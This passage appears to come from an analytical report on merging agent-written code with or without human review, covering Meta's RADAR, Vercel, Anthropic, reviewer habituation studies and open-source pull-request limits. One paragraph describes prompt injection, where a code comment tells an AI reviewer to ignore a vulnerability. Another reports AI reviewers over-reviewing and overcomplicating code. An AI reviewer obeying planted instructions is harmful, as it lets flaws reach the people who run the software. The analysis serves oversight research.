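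*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) uses a company's records to test whether lenient review let more faults through. After merging a pull request labelled as AI-written, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week than after their other merges. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which faulty code shouldn't cause, so they seem to have been busier in general. The records didn't show which files each fix changed, so lenient review may still have let through slightly more faults.

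None of these studies isolates the effect of review on agents' code. That would require comparing reviewed and unreviewed merges of agent-written code that were otherwise alike.

### Three ways the comparison can mislead

Teams tend to review the changes that worry them, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest, so reviewed changes can need more repairs even if review helps. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that, within the same repository, an agent merge with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix. Reviewers probably didn't cause the faults, since difficult changes attract more discussion and also go wrong more often.

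Projects also differ in how quickly they find faults. Thousands of customers may expose a postage error within an hour, while no one may ever notice the same error in an abandoned hobby project. If popular projects also review more, code that gets more review will appear to have more faults. As with merge rates, the mix of projects can reverse a result. When *Who Finishes the Job?* pooled all its repositories, the merges that needed fixes had slightly fewer review items than the others, although within individual repositories they had more.

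Newer code has had less time to fail. Giving every merge the same follow-up period largely solves this, but some measures favor newer code by design. Khosravani and Mockus looked at the last commit to a file before a human fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had written that commit only a third as often as expected from its share of the project's commits, which they take as evidence against the idea that AI commits introduce more defects. But those earlier commits come from a time when agents wrote less of the code. If agents' share is growing, the figure will be too low even if their code is as faulty as human code.

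### A matched comparison

A team can deal with the first two problems by comparing changes of similar risk within one repository. In an invented example, a team merges 400 agent pull requests in a quarter, and a colleague reviews half of them. Someone rates each change as low or high risk based on its first version, then counts confirmed fixes within 90 days of the merge.

| Risk | Reviewed | Needed a fix | Unreviewed | Needed a fix |
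|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 1 (2%) | 150 | 6 (4%) |
| High | 150 | 15 (10%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| **All** | **200** | **16 (8%)** | **200** | **16 (8%)** |

At each level of risk, unreviewed changes needed a fix twice as often as reviewed ones. This difference disappears in the totals because colleagues reviewed most of the risky changes.

The shop can make the comparison more precise by pairing each unreviewed merge with a reviewed one of the same type and similar size, in similar files and from the same month. It should use each pull request's size when it was opened and shouldn't match on the number of comments or commits, because review changes those. Whoever confirms the fixes shouldn't know which changes had a reviewer.

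Suppose this gives 100 pairs, half of them high risk. In 10 pairs only the unreviewed change needed a fix, in four only the reviewed one did, in two both did, and in 84 neither did. Pairs where both changes had the same outcome don't favour either side, so the comparison uses only the other 14. Dividing 10 by 4 gives a paired odds ratio of 2.5. Barrak and colleagues used this measure and McNemar's test to compare flaws in infrastructure code written by agents and by people. The test shows how easily chance could produce such a split.

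If review made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would still occur about 18% of the time, so 100 pairs are too few. With 400 pairs and the same pattern, the split would be 40 to 16, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. If fix rates were closer to the 4.5% that *Who Finishes the Job?* found for agents' merges, the shop would need nearer to a thousand pairs. Few repositories have that many, but researchers could combine pairs from several repositories, as long as both changes in each pair come from the same repository.

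Matching can't remove every difference between reviewed and unreviewed changes. A developer may ask for a review because of a worry that isn't in the record. Some "unreviewed" changes will also have been read by someone who left no record of it, as Duma and colleagues warn, which would make review look less useful than it is. A team can avoid the first problem by choosing at random which changes a colleague reviews, among those it would be willing to merge with or without review.

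## Merging without a human reviewer by design

Some companies have decided which changes they will merge without a reviewer. In 2022, Meta required someone to review every change, "without exception". By May 2026, its automated system, RADAR, had merged more than 331,000 changes under rules that can waive human review. Unreviewed merges under such rules raise the no-review rate as much as merges where somebody skipped a required review, but someone chose the rules in advance, and colleagues can ask that person to defend them.

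### How RADAR works

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) as a series of filters. A change that fails any of them goes to a human reviewer.

At Meta, an AI agent called RACER can make code changes, such as deleting an unused function, by following "runbooks", which are stored instructions for one kind of task. RADAR, the system that screens these changes, first checks the runbook's record. Over the past 60 days, the runbook must have had no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of merged changes. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes, depending on its record. If two runbooks produce identical edits but one has a history of reverts, RADAR blocks that one and lets the other continue.

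Regardless of the runbook's record, RADAR won't merge changes to open-source code, code covered by US financial reporting law, or anything that needs extra reviews.

The Diff Risk Score comes next. It is a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause trouble, mainly a production incident. Meta developed it for code freezes, such as the holiday shopping week. According to Meta (2025), some teams used to stop shipping code during these periods, and the score let them continue with lower-risk changes. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents, which leaves the other 40% among the unflagged changes.

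A language model then checks whether every edit is of a type that Meta considers safe, such as removing unused code, reformatting or adding tests, and looks for warning signs such as logic errors and security flaws. RADAR accepts the change only if it passes both checks and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Counting new tests as safe is questionable because unreviewed tests can hide faults, but RADAR partly guards against this by excluding runbooks with "test" in their names.

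If the deletion passes, RADAR merges it after a delay unless a person rejects it first. If nobody looks at it during the delay, it merges without human review.

RADAR has different rules for changes from other sources. The table gives typical risk cutoffs, but each part of the company can set its own. One has effectively turned off the risk score for bots and relies on the AI review instead.

| Source of the change | Risk cutoff | AI reads each change | Human review of each change |
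|---|---|---|---|
| Script that makes fixed edits | None | No | None required |
| Script that uses AI to write edits | Safest 20% | Yes | None required |
| RACER runbook | Safest 20%, or 50% for trusted runbooks | Yes | None required |
| Developer | Safest 5% | Yes | After the merge, or none |

A developer can use RADAR only if they have enough experience and are part of an on-call rotation. If their change passes, they can merge it at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. If it passes a stricter set of checks, they can skip the later review too. Developers can also ignore RADAR's result and wait for a colleague to review the change.

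### RADAR's results

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, with up to 25,000 reviews a day. Adams and colleagues don't give Meta's total number of merges or say how many of RADAR's merges a person reviewed afterwards, so the share of Meta's merges that no person reviewed can't be calculated from these figures.

Changes that RADAR reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and were linked to production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to fail, so both rates would be low even if its AI review had no effect.

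The real gap may also be smaller. Adams and colleagues divide reverts and incidents by all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge. Some of those may never have merged, so they couldn't have been reverted or caused incidents. If every revert and incident came from the changes RADAR did merge, those changes would have just over half the revert rate of other changes and about 1/31 of the incident rate.

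Meta also relaxed a risk cutoff from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this didn't make merges less safe, but they report one revert rate and one incident rate for the whole period. Those averages could hide a higher failure rate among the newly eligible changes.

According to a footnote, experts examined all the production incidents. They apparently judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, though the wording is unclear. This is useful evidence, but the paper doesn't give the number of incidents, and it is hard to judge afterwards what a reviewer would have noticed.

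Meta could test this better by comparing changes just inside the safest 50%, which can skip human review, with changes just outside it, which still need review. The two groups are about equally risky, so if the reviewed changes needed fewer fixes after merging, human review would be the most likely reason.

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% cut would bring it to zero. DX's *What are code reviews even for* interprets the figure to mean that changes closed 3.3 times as fast, or in about 70% less time.

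### PyTorch, Vercel and Customer.io

PyTorch, an open-source library for building AI models, has a tool called GreenLight that lets an AI reviewer approve maintainers' pull requests. It appears to have come from a plan that PyTorch (2026) published in May for an open-source version of RADAR. The plan limits AI approvals to maintainers who can already approve changes to the files in question. Its stated aim is to speed up pull requests that are already easy to review without lowering the standard for merging. According to the same document, PyTorch doesn't accept unreviewed AI-generated code in its main repository.

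An AI approval at PyTorch would therefore replace the second person, while a trusted maintainer would still be responsible as the author. RADAR's rules for bots go further because they don't require anyone to have read the change.

The web hosting company Vercel uses a simpler system with two risk classes. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, its AI agent approves low-risk pull requests, and that approval satisfies branch protection. High-risk ones still need a person. Vercel introduced the system in phases. The agent first classified pull requests without affecting how anyone worked, then posted its reasons so engineers could challenge them, and finally began approving.

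Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review, a result it calculates is compatible with a true revert rate of up to 0.6%. If the normal rate for such easy changes were 0.2%, Vercel would expect one or two reverts among 671 and would see none about a quarter of the time. The result therefore rules out a large increase in reverts but not a small one.

Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports that Customer.io, which makes marketing software, had no production incidents after 500 AI-approved pull requests, and that merge time fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. This sample is even smaller, so it has the same limitation.

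### Who approves changes at Anthropic

Anthropic (2026) reports in an engineering article that it merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The second figure appears to be a peak, since Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the article's chart as showing about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. Comparing a monthly average with one of the busiest days exaggerates the growth, though the increase would still be very large with a fairer comparison.

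The chart also shows that Antique, Anthropic's own review tool, had almost completely replaced pull requests by mid-July, so counting only pull requests would have made it look as if Anthropic had nearly stopped changing its code.

Anthropic's statements about who approves these changes differ. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced Anthropic's AI reviewer, says the reviewer won't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton likewise says that engineers set the intent and own the final approval, even though an internal version of Claude Tag, which people can use from Slack, merges more than half of all code. Both can be true, since an agent can carry out a merge that a person has approved.

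In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) explains that a classifier decides whether each pull request needs approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Before the pull request is opened, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the change. Once it is open, several agents look for bugs and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate security review follows, and unresolved findings from either review block the merge.

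The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, and that person can be the author. Under this plan, most merges would have no independent human review.

Willison reported in July that people at Anthropic still reviewed critical changes to Claude Code by hand, while the team relied increasingly on automated review for the product's "outer layers". Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* asks for experts to review security-sensitive code and for lawyers to review legal risk. Anthropic's advice to customers is stricter than the Claude Code team's own practice. *AI in the PR review loop* tells them to require a code owner's approval, and suggests that people judge whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable.

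Wang reports that merges to Claude Code more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20%. The figures combine all merges, so they don't show the revert rate for changes merged without a human reviewer.

### The case for skipping human review

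*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the most sweeping argument. It argues that agents can now meet every goal of code review more cheaply than people. An agent can read the whole file, its history and its tests, then write a fix and run it. It can do this equally thoroughly at any hour.

Monperrus also argues that having people review agents' code is a dead end. Agents can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing errors that are nearly invisible in a diff, so people approve whatever looks right. Agents also write code faster than people can read it, so the review queue grows and reviewers have less time for each change. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and code where the law requires a named person to be accountable.

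Human attention seems to be running short. At Meta, changes per developer rose by 51% in a year while the lines in each change roughly doubled, so each developer now produces about three times as much code. If reviewers gave every change the same effort, they would have less time for the dangerous ones.

Requiring human review of low-risk changes may also add little if reviewers typically leave them unaltered. According to Vercel, more than half of human approvals before the new system came without comments, and 18% took less than five minutes.

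Other parts of Monperrus's argument are weaker. Monperrus claims that people rubber-stamp agents' code but cites a paper from 2015, long before these agents existed. Monperrus also calls agent reviews "deterministic", but VeeReview's verdicts sometimes changed when Dautovi and Wu reran it.

Wang argues more narrowly that whether a human read the code is an "imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong and which check would catch it. That is a fair criticism of using the no-review rate to measure faults. But Wang also says that review builds shared understanding of the code, and for that purpose it matters a great deal whether a person read it.

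### How good are AI reviewers?

In a study of 3,109 pull requests, published in April 2026, developers merged 45.2% of those that only AI had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. The difference in merge rates doesn't show that AI reviewers are worse at finding defects.

Suppose 30 out of 100 pull requests contain a serious fault. If a reviewer finds all 30 and their authors abandon them, the merge rate is 70%, while a reviewer who approves everything has a merge rate of 100%. The groups may also differ for reasons unrelated to review. If no person has commented on a pull request, perhaps nobody wanted the change, and it would have stayed unmerged whatever the AI reviewer wrote.

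Measuring defect detection requires changes with known faults, so that researchers can count how many the AI reviewer finds and how many of its warnings are false. Anthropic's best-known figure for its AI reviewer is the share of pull requests with substantive review comments, which rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the reviewer. Many more changes therefore received detailed feedback, but the figure doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer found or how much of the feedback was right.

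A developer's own records give a more direct, though much smaller, test. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) covers 51 occasions when a second AI model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug on 29 of them, or 57%. The logs come from one person, who may have asked for a second opinion mostly on difficult changes. The figures also don't show how many of the bugs Claude would have found if it had looked again. Even so, Claude's approval was a poor guarantee that these changes had no serious bugs.

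AI reviewers can also raise too many concerns. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a Claude Code pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code. Willison quotes Anthropic's warning that reviews in which an AI model hunts for flaws can be "myopic". Engineers had to stop Claude from overcomplicating parts of its new system in response to hypothetical problems.

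### Objections to automatic approval

If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may make a mistake and then fail to notice it for the same reason. Suppose the writing agent's own checks miss 20% of faults and the reviewer also misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both, but if they miss exactly the same faults, 20% do, as many as without the reviewer.

Monperrus accepts this risk and proposes several independent reviewers, possibly based on different models, that must all agree before a merge. The bugs in paddo's logs suggest this could help. It would also produce more false alarms, and paddo points out that every AI reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude.

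An AI reviewer can also be tricked by instructions hidden in the code, such as a comment telling it to ignore a vulnerability. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this. RADAR's exclusion of open-source code and PyTorch's restriction to maintainers probably reduce the danger, because they make it harder for a stranger to get a change reviewed by the AI. They don't protect against someone who has taken over a trusted account.

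Another objection is that people stop understanding their own software. InfoQ reports Anthropic's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code. That was probably true of most large products before agents, but each part usually had a few people who knew it well. Monperrus replies that agents can explain code whenever someone asks, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace the conversations that review used to prompt. But explanations on request don't help much if someone doesn't know there is anything to ask about. Adams and colleagues think the loss is acceptable for the kinds of change RADAR handles now, but warn that it may not stay acceptable as RADAR handles more.

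The remaining worry is that nobody is answerable when an automatically approved change does harm. A developer who opened the change can still be responsible for it, and one heading in Wang's article reads "You land it, you own it". This works less well for a bot that finds its own tasks and merges thousands of changes. The obvious person to hold responsible then is whoever decided that the bot's changes could skip review, but this is reasonable only if the company has recorded who made that decision.

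### Counting merges that followed a rule

A team should report merges that have no human reviewer by design separately from lapses, where someone skipped a review that the rules required. In an invented example, an online shop lets software merge low-risk changes after an AI review. It merges 1,000 changes in November.

| Risk class | Merged | Reviewed by a person | Unreviewed, as the rule allows | Unreviewed, against the rules |
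|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 240 | 350 | 10 |
| Medium | 300 | 270 | 0 | 30 |
| High | 100 | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **605** | **350** | **45** |

Of the merges, 39.5% had no human review, and 350 of those 395 followed the rule. The other 45 broke it and need investigating, starting with the five high-risk ones. The ten low-risk ones might have merged before the AI review had finished.

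Changing the rule can reduce the number of lapses without anyone reading more code. If the shop extends the rule to medium-risk changes in December and everyone behaves as before, lapses fall from 45 to 15. The report should therefore give the rule's wording, the date it took effect and the name of the person who approved it. For a company like Meta, where each part sets its own cutoffs, the report should name the person who approved the rule in each part.

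A team can count a merge as following the rule only if it has a record of the risk class, the AI reviewer's verdict and the version of the rule for the exact revision it merged. If any of these is missing, the merge belongs in a separate "unknown" column. A change that a colleague reviews after the merge should still count as unreviewed at the time, but the team should also note how many such reviews took place within, say, a week.

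The risk classes need checking too, because a change the software classifies as low-risk can be merged without human review. The shop could ask people to rate the risk of a random 100 of the 350 changes without seeing the original labels. If they rate four as high-risk, about 14 of the 350 were probably high-risk.

An outside researcher can rarely tell whether a pull request was merged without human review by design. On GitHub, an approval from an AI reviewer's account suggests that a rule allowed it, but the rule itself may be private. The safest label for those merges is "approved by AI, policy unknown".

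## Judging whether review keeps pace

Automatic approval leaves people more time for the changes that still need a reviewer, but agents can use up that time by producing more of those changes. A team can judge whether its reviewers are keeping up by comparing the hours of review that incoming changes need with the hours its reviewers have available.

### When twice as many changes arrive

Suppose the online shop has five reviewers who each spend six hours a week on review, for a total of 30 hours. At 40 minutes a change, they can review 45 changes a week, which is how many arrive. Then the developers start using agents, and the number of changes rises to 90 a week.

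If the shop can't find more reviewing time, something has to give. The table shows what happens if it relies on only one response.

| Response | Result each week | Where to look in the repository's data |
|---|---|---|
| Let the queue grow | 45 more changes waiting | Number of open pull requests, time until the first human review |
| Review faster | 20 minutes per change instead of 40 | Comments per review, share of approvals without a comment |
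| Skip reviews | 45 changes merged without one | No-review rate |
| Admit fewer changes | 45 turned away unread | Pull requests closed without a review |

The shop can't let the queue grow for long. After four weeks, 180 changes would be waiting, and at 45 reviews a week, a new one would wait four weeks for review.

Real teams usually mix these responses, which makes each one harder to see. The shop might turn away 15 changes, merge 20 without review, leave five in the queue and review the other 50 in 36 minutes each, which uses exactly 1,800 minutes. Someone watching only the queue would see five extra changes a week and conclude that the reviewers were nearly keeping up.

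The calculation also assumes that changes stay the same size. If they grow by three quarters and review time grows in proportion, each one needs 70 minutes and the team can review only about 26 a week.

### One company's records

The best data on these responses come from a mid-sized company that sells customer support software. In June 2025, its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

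Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share where a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%.

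Percentages alone don't show how much reviewing people still did. The next table converts them into counts, assuming the starting percentages apply to early 2025.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| **Pull requests** | **100** | **310** |

People commented on two thirds more pull requests than before, even though the share with comments nearly halved. Most of that increase came from more reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

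The company therefore added reviewers, skipped more reviews and approved more changes without comment. It also let the queue grow for a while. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. This figure fell in early 2026.

Reviewers hadn't caught up, despite that fall. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because more changes skipped this slower kind of review. A team that reports only its total time to merge could mistake skipped reviews for faster ones.

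Reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-written changes more than others. After the mandate, adjusting for size, pull requests the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the same author's other pull requests that month. They received 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. By the end, about 90% of pull requests had the label, so the decline in review affected nearly all changes.

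The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But many faults don't lead to a revert. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and a public target to meet, so other companies may have had different results.

### Other measurements of review time

LinearB's *AI in software development* (2026), which draws on 8.1 million pull requests, reports that pull requests from AI agents waited 17.6 hours for a review, compared with 3.4 hours for unassisted work, but that reviewers then dealt with them faster. At the company above, by contrast, AI-written changes waited only slightly longer for a reviewer, and most of the extra time came after the first review.

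Fast reviews in LinearB's data may often be fast rejections, since only 32.7% of AI pull requests merged within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of unassisted ones. LinearB sells software for measuring engineering teams. Its headline figures don't compare similar changes by the same authors, whereas the company study does.

An AI reviewer may also add work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) finds that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, people submitted about 8% more pull requests and bots about 5% more. If the shop received 8% more changes than the original 45, its reviewers would have 37 minutes for each change instead of 40. The AI reviewer would have to save them three minutes per change to offset the increase.

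Developers merged an average of 43.2 million pull requests a month across GitHub in 2025, according to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025). GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* puts the figure above 90 million by mid-2026. These totals don't count reviewers, so they can't show whether review kept pace with this growth.

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, doesn't fill this gap. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) based the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* on survey answers from nearly 5,000 people and more than 100 hours of qualitative data, not on logs of review time. They conclude that AI amplifies the strengths and weaknesses an organisation already has.

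### Do reviewers get less careful with practice?

Reviewers who have approved many good changes from an agent may start to look less closely at the next one, so a team can halve its reviewing time without deciding to. Psychologists call this kind of decline habituation. *Habituation at the Gate* (June 2026) uses the AIDev dataset to look for it in human reviews of agents' pull requests from January to July 2025.

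The researchers compared the earliest and latest reviews by each of the 400 people who had reviewed at least 10 of these pull requests. Together, these people had submitted 11,429 reviews.

| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that formally requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
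| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and line comments fell by 22%. The 14.5-point rise is the difference between the two extremes, so it overstates the change over a reviewer's whole history. Between the first and second halves of people's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, or about 7 points. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

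The median time from opening a pull request to a review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half to 13.5 in the second. The researchers guess, based on the comments, that reviewers had longer queues and spent less time looking at the code.

The rise in approvals of agents' work does not seem to come from reviewers becoming more lenient towards everyone, since that would have raised approvals of people's work too. Between January and July, approvals rose from 30.7% to 41.7% of reviews of agents' work. In reviews of 6,618 human-written pull requests from the same repositories, approvals fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

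### Three other explanations

The agents may simply have improved. All four main agents in the study received updates during those months. The comparison with people's work can't rule this out, because better agents would also raise approvals of agents' work without changing approvals of people's work.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date, and found that experience mattered much more. The two effects are hard to separate because experience and the date increase together for any one reviewer, and half of the reviewers had 17 or fewer reviews to analyze.

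Approval rates can also rise because agents need fewer rounds of correction. The study calculates the rate per review rather than per pull request, and one pull request can have several reviews. A rate of 27.9% means one approval for every 3.6 reviews, and 42.4% means one for every 2.4. If an agent gets a change right after one round of comments instead of two, its approval rate goes up even if the reviewer is just as strict.

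Developers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. The researchers found that the size of agents' pull requests hardly changed, but tasks of the same size can differ in difficulty. A 40-line correction to a help page is much easier to get right than 40 lines of payment code. This explanation fits Copilot especially well because its reviewers are often the people who assigned the work, so they get as much practice choosing tasks as reviewing results.

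The evidence is also strongest for Copilot, where the approval rate rose by 9.1 points among its 241 repeat reviewers. The rate rose by 3.8 points for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and fell by 1.4 for Cursor, but the margins of error for these three include no change.

Finally, reviewers may have learned which changes they can trust an agent to make. Someone who has seen an agent rename variables correctly 50 times can reasonably spend less time checking the 51st. The researchers think that learned trust would not change how deeply reviewers inspect code, so they read the fall in comments as a sign of habituation. Reviewers whose approvals rose most did tend to have the largest fall in comments. But reviewers write less when they find nothing wrong, so better code, easier tasks and well-placed trust would all produce the same pattern.

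The study is good evidence that reviewers changed how they treated agents' work in early 2025, but much weaker evidence that they became careless. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure whether the agents' code improved.

Counting faults after the merge would help, but the count could fall even as review gets worse. Suppose 20 of an agent's first 100 pull requests contain a fault and the reviewer catches 12, so eight get merged. A year later, only 10 in 100 are faulty and the reviewer catches three, so seven get merged. The number of merged faults has fallen, but the share the reviewer catches has dropped from 60% to 30%. Planting known defects in test changes would reveal the decline, provided the team gives equally difficult defects to new and experienced reviewers.

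### Looking for the same drift in what reviewers write

Reviewers who stopped paying attention might write vaguer or more repetitive comments. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested this in September with 10,104 line comments by the same group of reviewers. It measured how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the words were, how often comments named specific pieces of code, and whether comments asked a question, proposed an action or included code.

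None of the four measures showed a steady decline as reviewers gained experience. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last. Together with the June results, this suggests that reviewers wrote fewer comments but made them about as detailed as before. This is slight evidence against the idea that they had stopped thinking about the code.

Yu and colleagues did find a change using sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. Each reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than randomly shuffling the same comments would produce, but the direction of the change varied between reviewers.

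Such a change may not reflect how carefully someone reviews, since a reviewer who worked on the login page in March and the search box in June would also write different comments in those months. The embeddings also weren't very useful for spotting experienced reviewers. A model that used them to predict whether comments came from the later half of a reviewer's history scored 0.74, while always guessing "later" scores 0.71.

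Yu led both studies, and both use the same reviews, so the September paper isn't independent confirmation that approvals rose. The June paper reports that approvals of human pull requests declined, while the September paper reports no clear direction. Either result is evidence against reviewers becoming more lenient overall, but a real decline would make the contrast with agents much greater.

### How coverage can rise while scrutiny falls

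Agarwal and colleagues found that a falling share of agents' pull requests got no review, and they point out that this trend runs opposite to the habituation result. Both findings can be true, because a larger share of changes can get some review even as reviewers look less closely.

Suppose a project merges 100 agent pull requests in May and reviews 50 of them for 30 minutes each. The following February it merges another 100 and reviews 88, but for only 15 minutes each. The no-review rate has fallen from 50% to 12%, but total reviewing time has also fallen, from 1,500 minutes to 1,320.

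The periods also barely overlap, since the habituation data end in July 2025 and most of the fall in the no-review rate came later. The habituation data follow individuals, while the no-review rate pools whole projects, where careful newcomers can replace reviewers who have grown tired.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured review coverage and comment rates in open-source repositories for AI research and development. Among pull requests with no sign of AI use, the share with a review stayed around 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026. By June 2026, however, the rate of comments on them had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level. For pull requests with signs of AI use, it had fallen to 36% of that level.

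Over the same period, the number of lines of code the typical regular contributor submitted nearly tripled. Coverage barely changed, so a team that tracked only coverage would have missed the increase.

AI reviewers may now catch the small problems that people used to comment on, so fewer comments don't prove that people read less. The drop in comments on pull requests without signs of AI use also has more than one possible cause. Some of those pull requests probably contain AI-written code that left no mark, and reviewers busy with agents' work may have less time for everyone else's.

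Pull requests with signs of AI use typically had a review rate about eight percentage points lower than the others, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The rate fell below 30% for people running fleets of agents.

### Apache DataFusion

Public projects have an extra problem because anyone can submit code to them. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026), a maintainer of Apache DataFusion, open-source software for running database queries, describes what happened when agents' pull requests began to arrive faster than people could review them.

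The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Some accounts had submitted more than 500 pull requests, and several had sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days.

Lamb used to feel that anyone who had taken the trouble to prepare a change deserved a proper review. That made sense while preparing one took real effort, but a short instruction to an agent can now create hours of work for somebody else. The project responded with several rules:

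- Contributors without permission to change the code directly can have at most three pull requests open at once, not counting drafts.
- Agents may open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and maintainers quickly close those that lack it.
- A script labels accounts that open large numbers of pull requests. Maintainers close these accounts' work sooner if nobody answers review comments, or if the answers are plainly unedited agent output.
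- Automated tests run in the contributor's own copy of the project, using the contributor's share of GitHub's computing time.

The last rule brought the time to run tests back down to minutes, after some days in the autumn when tests took more than seven hours to start. This freed up computers, but the project was mainly short of reviewers.

The other rules haven't stopped the queue from growing. Lamb wrote on 1 December that the number of open pull requests was still climbing and didn't expect that to change. The queue might have grown faster without the rules, but there is no similar project without such rules to compare it with.

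A per-person limit also does little to contain the total number of open pull requests as more people contribute. With a limit of three, 50 outside contributors can keep 150 pull requests open, and 150 contributors can keep 450 open. Apache DataFusion's contributor guide tells people who reach the limit to wait for a merge or close a pull request, so the limit at least makes them prioritize.

Some maintainers seemed to be approving changes solely because a coding agent had, so Lamb now also reviews approved pull requests before they merge and requests changes much more often. One change shrank from more than 1,200 lines of code and tests to 191 that clearly showed what was different. In another case, asking the author to read the code comments and rewrite them in their own words cut the additions from 1,526 lines to 1,164.

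This takes time the project is already short of, but it leaves less code for people to maintain. It also shows why a growing queue isn't always a bad sign, since DataFusion could clear its queue in an afternoon by approving everything in it.

### Other projects' admission rules

DataFusion's limit works like a feature GitHub introduced for all projects in 2026. Maintainers set the limit and can exempt people they trust. Pull requests that an agent opens count towards its user's limit. GitHub's announcement quotes maintainers who like the feature, including one who says it made the team want to review pull requests again, but it gives no figures on queues or review times.

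Nobody seems to know what the right limit is. MapServer, which makes software for publishing maps online, also settled on three open pull requests from users without write access. The maintainer who set the limit explains in *Limit open pull requests from users without write access* (Rouault, 2026) that agents were sending pull requests he was personally unwilling to review. A colleague agreed to three and added, "your guess is as good as mine".

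Godot (2026), the project behind a free game engine, calls review its largest bottleneck and has adopted much stricter rules. Contributors with three or fewer merged pull requests need permission before adding a feature or reorganising a large part of the code. The new policy also bans autonomous agents and substantial pieces of AI-written code, and requires a person to approve every change.

Godot's maintainers worry about losing future reviewers as well as about the volume of pull requests. They put up with the tedium of reviewing partly because a newcomer who learns from the feedback may become a reviewer. If an agent wrote the code and no person learns from the feedback, the review doesn't help to solve the shortage of reviewers. DataFusion accepts AI-written code if a person has properly supervised it, so its policy depends on maintainers being able to tell whether someone has.

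Both approaches give contributors a reason to remove an agent's marks, which would make agents' share of the work look smaller than it is.

The strictest rule is to accept no outside pull requests. The team behind tldraw, a drawing tool, automatically closes all of them, according to Latent Space. This gives the team full control over how much it has to review, but it also shuts out careful contributors.

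The no-review rate counts only merged changes, so it leaves out these refusals. If the shop refuses half of its 90 changes unread and reviews the rest properly, its no-review rate is zero. It should therefore also publish how many it refused, so that readers don't conclude that its reviewers handled all 90.

### Who sends the extra work?

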